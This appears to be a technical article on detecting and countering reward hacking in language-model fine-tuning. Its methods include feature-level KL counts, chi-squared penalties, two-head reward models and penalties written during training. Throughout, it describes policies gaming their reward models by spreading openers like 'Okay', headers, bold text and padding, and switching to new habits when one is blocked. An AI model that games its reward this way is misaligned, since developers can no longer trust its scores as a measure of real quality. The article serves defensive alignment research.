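Counting headers is the simplest way to find out whether they are spreading. A rise from 5% to 12% of replies takes only about 0.04 nats of KL, but an ordinary significance test comparing 200 replies from before training with 200 from after detects it about 70% of the time. Because the reference model doesn't change, a developer can count headers in several thousand of its replies once and reuse the result. The test then detects the rise about 95% of the time with 200 replies from each new checkpoint.

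Estimates of total KL are too noisy to detect the small change the feature causes. In Amini and colleagues' experiment with film reviews, the KL estimate for a single response had a standard deviation of about 3.6 nats. An average over 200 responses would therefore have a standard error of 0.25 nats, more than six times that change.

### From counts to KL

A developer can compute a feature-level KL by putting the feature's rates before and after training into the two-outcome formula, then log it next to the total KL. The feature-level KL is a lower bound on the total, so the gap between them limits how much else can have changed. If the total is 8 nats and the feature-level KL for headers is 3, at most 5 nats remain for everything other than the header rate.

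Adding up the KL divergences for several features can count the same change twice. Suppose headers and bullet lists both rise from 5% to 60% of replies. Each change alone adds 1.14 nats, but if every reply has both or neither, the two together also add 1.14 nats. The developer can avoid this by counting how often each combination occurs (headers only, lists only, both, neither) and summing q ln(q/p) over the four.

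Counting combinations of features can also reveal a change that separate counts miss. If two features start out independent, each in 50% of replies, and end up always appearing together, still in 50% of replies, the KL divergence over their combinations is 0.69 nats even though neither rate has changed. Ten features have 1,024 combinations, though, so a few hundred replies are enough only for a short list of features.

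### Features nobody listed

Counting works only for features that someone has thought of. OpenAI removed the reward linked to its models' mentions of goblins only after people had noticed them. To search more widely, a developer can count every word, opening phrase and formatting symbol in samples from both models and rank them by feature-level KL. Testing 1,000 words at the usual 5% threshold would flag about 50 that hadn't changed, so the flagged words need a second test on fresh samples. The trainer also computes a log ratio for every token, so a developer can easily list the tokens that add the most KL.

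These lists would include "Okay" and "galactic" but would probably miss a habit such as repeating the patient's story before asking a question, because the words differ each time. Baldo and colleagues used a language model to look for such habits. Every five training steps, they gave it 32 replies, two from each of 16 prompts, with their scores and a label showing whether each had beaten its group's average. They asked it to describe faults in the high-scoring replies and kept a fault only if it appeared for at least two prompts.

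In a sample of only 32, a habit that occurs in 5% of replies regardless of the prompt will appear for two or more prompts about 47% of the time, and a habit that occurs in 1% will do so 4% of the time. The method therefore tends to find habits only after they have begun to spread, and the model must still recognize them as faults.

### A higher price for rare features

Instead of targeting a named feature, a developer could penalize a different divergence. Where KL averages the log ratio of policy to reference probability, chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts one:

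χ²( π ‖ π_ref ) = E over y from π of [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] − 1

In the "Okay" example, the ratio is 60 for the 60% of replies with the opener and 0.40 for the rest, so the divergence is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 0.40 − 1, or 35.2. For any single feature, the formula simplifies to

χ² = (q − p)² / ( p(1 − p) )

As with KL, this is the least divergence that the change requires.

| Base rate p | New rate q | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Ratio |
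|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 76% | 0.45 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 5% | 60% | 1.14 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| 1% | 60% | 2.09 | 35 | 17 |
| 0.1% | 60% | 3.47 | 359 | 103 |

For small changes, chi-squared is about twice KL whatever the base rate, so some authors halve it. For large changes, replacing KL with chi-squared increases the penalty on rare features much more than on common ones. If a feature with base rate p comes to appear in every response, KL is ln(1/p) and chi-squared is 1/p − 1. For a base rate of 5%, KL is about 3 and chi-squared is 19.

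Chi-squared also penalizes rare improvements more heavily. In the earlier medical example, always giving the correct dose produces about twice as much KL as always giving the more common wrong one, but nearly five times as much chi-squared (19 against 4). Chi-squared is always at least e^KL − 1, so large changes of any kind incur a very large penalty. A policy 6 nats from its reference has a chi-squared of 402 or more.

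To compare the penalties fairly, we should therefore hold the improvement in quality fixed. We again assume that quality is normally distributed and independent of the feature, and we set β separately for each penalty so that the optimal policy improves quality by two standard deviations.

| Feature | Rate under a KL penalty | Rate under a chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate 30%, bonus 1 point | 76% | 80% |
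| Base rate 1%, bonus 2 points | 36% | 18% |

The chi-squared penalty halves the rate of the rare feature but leaves the common one slightly more frequent than the KL penalty does. In this idealized case, it would help against an opener that the reference model seldom uses but wouldn't help against lists. The developer doesn't have to name any feature in advance, but the penalty shifts optimization toward features that are already common.

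### Two arguments for chi-squared

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the correlation between a judge's score and the true reward. The correlation, ρ, holds for responses from the starting policy and can break down as training moves away from it. They define reward hacking as optimization that leaves the true reward below the starting policy's. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the starting policy, they prove that

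true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · ( judge's gain − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ² ) )

The bound is exact in the header example. Suppose the judge's only error is a fixed bonus for headers, unrelated to quality, and the policy changes only how often it uses them. The square-root term then equals the gain in the judge's score, whatever the size of the bonus and the header rates before and after the change, so the bound correctly gives a true gain of zero. A penalty on √χ² with the coefficient that the theorem suggests would cancel the header bonus at every rate.

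The developer has to know ρ to set that coefficient, and for rare features a small error in ρ matters a lot. If headers have a base rate of 1% and a bonus of one standard deviation of quality, ρ is 0.995. A developer who rounded this to 1 would apply no penalty.

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained language models with each penalty, using a smaller reward model as the judge and a larger one as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs at each penalty's best coefficient.

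| Training | True reward | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 16.37 | 0.00 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

Either penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. Chi-squared's 0.13-point advantage is half the spread of the KL runs, so its clearer benefit is that its results varied less. These rewards don't show whether headers or openers became rarer, and a larger reward model may give high scores to the same formatting as a smaller one.

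The researchers found stronger evidence in four simulated environments, including traffic control and insulin dosing, where a policy takes many actions in sequence. Most of that evidence supports a different change, which is to penalize the combination of the situations a policy reaches and the actions it takes, rather than its choice of actions alone. Chi-squared beat KL in all four environments with the combined penalty, but KL was slightly ahead in three when only the choice of actions was penalized. The two approaches are the same for a chatbot that writes a single reply, so the combined penalty's advantage would apply only to longer interactions.

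Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, attribute the problem to missing data. A reward model trained on the reference model's responses may be accurate on common responses but badly wrong on rare ones. They show that its average error on the policy's responses is at most roughly √( (1 + χ²) · ε² ), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the policy from the reference model and ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the reference model's responses. This fits Dandapanthula and colleagues' earlier case, in which a judge looked accurate because the outputs it overrated were rare.

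Chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) changes one line of DPO, replacing log z with z + log z, where z is the ratio of policy to reference probability. This corresponds to penalizing KL plus half the chi-squared divergence. If rewards range from 0 to R and the penalty has weight β, the optimal policy can multiply a response's reference probability by at most about 1 + R/β, compared with about exp(R/β) under KL alone. At R/β = 10, these limits are roughly 11 and 22,000.

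In a small example, the reference model gives a decent answer half the time and two rare answers, one excellent and one worthless, 5% of the time each. The preference data include neither rare answer, so the reward model may confuse them. If it does, the optimal policy at β = 0.2 gives the worthless answer 53% of the time under a KL penalty and about 15% of the time under the combined penalty. Raising β would also protect the KL policy, but Huang and colleagues show that the policy would then learn too little from the correct rewards.

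Their guarantee assumes that the labelers' preferences are correct. It protects against errors on responses that the data barely cover, but a preference for lists can come from the labels themselves.

### Separating formatting from quality in the reward model

If the developer can name the feature, changing the reward is more direct. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model so that the sum of its two outputs, or heads, predicts people's preferences. An added loss pushes the first head's correlation with a formatting count, such as the number of bold words, toward zero, and pushes the second head's correlation as high as possible. The second head captures the formatting preference, and the first serves as a quality score.

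Bold appears in so few responses that a training batch may contain none, which makes the correlation unstable. The researchers therefore grouped the pairs that contained the pattern and skipped the extra loss for batches without it. The next table compares this version with an uncorrected reward model and with the simpler fix of deleting every pair in which either response had bold or a list. The last four columns show accuracy on RewardBench categories. All figures are percentages.

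| Training | Bold win rate | List win rate | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0 | 92.5 | 98.3 | 71.4 | 83.1 | 85.1 |
| Two heads, for bold | 54.5 | not reported | 98.0 | 72.5 | 83.3 | 88.6 |
| Two heads, for bold and lists | 50.5 | 53.0 | 97.2 | 72.8 | 82.9 | 89.7 |
| Deleting formatted pairs | 49.0 | 52.5 | 92.2 | 64.4 | 75.5 | 81.4 |

Two heads removed most of the bias with little loss of accuracy, and reasoning improved. Deletion also removed the bias, but it discarded 57% of the training pairs and lowered accuracy in every category. The grouping step was essential for bold text, because without it the same correction reduced chat accuracy to 84.2%.

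The accuracy figures probably understate the loss of useful formatting. Before testing, the researchers removed the RewardBench pairs in which only one response had bold or a list, to keep formatting from influencing the results. Those pairs would have tested whether the corrected model still rewards a list when it helps. The correction allows this, since a model can reward lists in a guide and penalize them in a condolence note while keeping the overall correlation near zero.

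A win rate of 54.5% is also consistent with a small bonus for bold. Under a weak KL penalty, a bonus that small could still make bold much more common, as could GPT-4o's slight preference for markdown.

Zhang and colleagues used the corrected model to rank existing language models, not to train a policy, so the experiment can't show whether training a policy on it would have increased another feature instead. Several Llama models fell by up to three places in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose two. The method also requires a program that counts each pattern, which is easy to write for bold text but not for flattery or templated empathy.

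### Penalties written during training

Baldo and colleagues turned the faults their language model described into penalties during training. Each round could add at most one penalty, and only if no existing penalty already covered the fault. A smaller model then checked every training reply for the listed faults, and each one it found lowered the reply's score by half a point. The system dropped a penalty once no sampled reply triggered it.

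If the smaller model detects every instance of a feature, a 0.5-point penalty lowers the reward model's bonus for that feature from Δ to Δ − 0.5. The feature then becomes rarer than it was in the reference model if Δ is less than 0.5, but still becomes more common, though more slowly than without the penalty, if Δ is greater.

The share of replies opening with "Okay" grew just as it had without penalties until a penalty that explicitly covered the opener took effect. A penalty for casual filler at the start of a reply, added at step 47, lists "Okay, so" among its examples. Benchmark scores in both counseling and story writing ended higher than with the reward model alone. "Late" is the average over steps 150 to 200.

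| Task | Late score, reward model only | Late score with penalties | Peak, reward model only | Peak with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling | 3.39 | 3.84 | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Stories | 56.0 | 60.8 | 58.9 | 62.1 |

Scores late in training with penalties were higher than the best checkpoint scores without them, so stopping the original runs early would not have done as well. The reward model's score was lower with penalties, at 0.92 instead of 1.00 for counseling. The model that wrote the penalties also judged the counseling benchmark, but two other judges found similar gains of 0.46 and 0.64 points. Each comparison used one run per condition.

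About half of the counseling gain came from the criterion for natural, unrepetitive replies, which rose by 1.14 points. Average scores on the other four criteria, including clinical accuracy and the relationship with the patient, rose by 0.19 to 0.35 points. The penalties could still suppress something useful in particular conversations.

The risk is clearest for explanations. Five of the 20 counseling penalties concern replies that explain why an exercise works or why a symptom matters. Despite the check for duplicates, a reply that triggered all five would lose 2.5 points, while the average reply scored about 1 on the reward model. Three of the five apply only to explanations the patient didn't request, but the other two also apply to requested ones.

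A developer doesn't need to know the features in advance, but does need one model that can recognize a fault and another that can check every reply for it. Checking adds computation throughout training. The approach can't prevent a habit from starting, because the system writes a penalty only after seeing the habit in several replies.

### Does the policy switch to another habit?

When Lyu and colleagues blocked a pattern that training had exploited, another soon replaced it. Penalties written during training should handle this better than a fixed list, because the system can add one when a new pattern appears. In the counseling run, the system was still adding penalties at step 187. Some of these may have targeted new patterns, and others old ones that it had been slow to detect.

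Baldo and colleagues tested a more permanent correction by retraining the reward model on the habits they had found. They built about 15,000 new pairs from the training replies and added them to the roughly 30,000 original pairs. In each new pair, the preferred reply triggered no penalty and scored high under the original reward model, while the rejected reply triggered at least one penalty. Accuracy on test preferences barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%.

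As before, a policy trained on the new reward model alone kept gaining reward while its benchmark score rose and then fell. Adding penalties written during training again improved the results. Most of the 15 faults the system found in that run were different from the original 20, but stacked questions and lengthy restatements of the patient's words appeared on both lists.

Part of the difference between the lists could be chance, since they come from separate runs and small samples of replies. But many of the original penalties targeted padding and long explanations, while the new list included almost the opposite fault, conversations that ended with a single word, such as "Night." The new pairs had taught the reward model to prefer replies without padding, and it may have learned to favor short replies even when they were abrupt.
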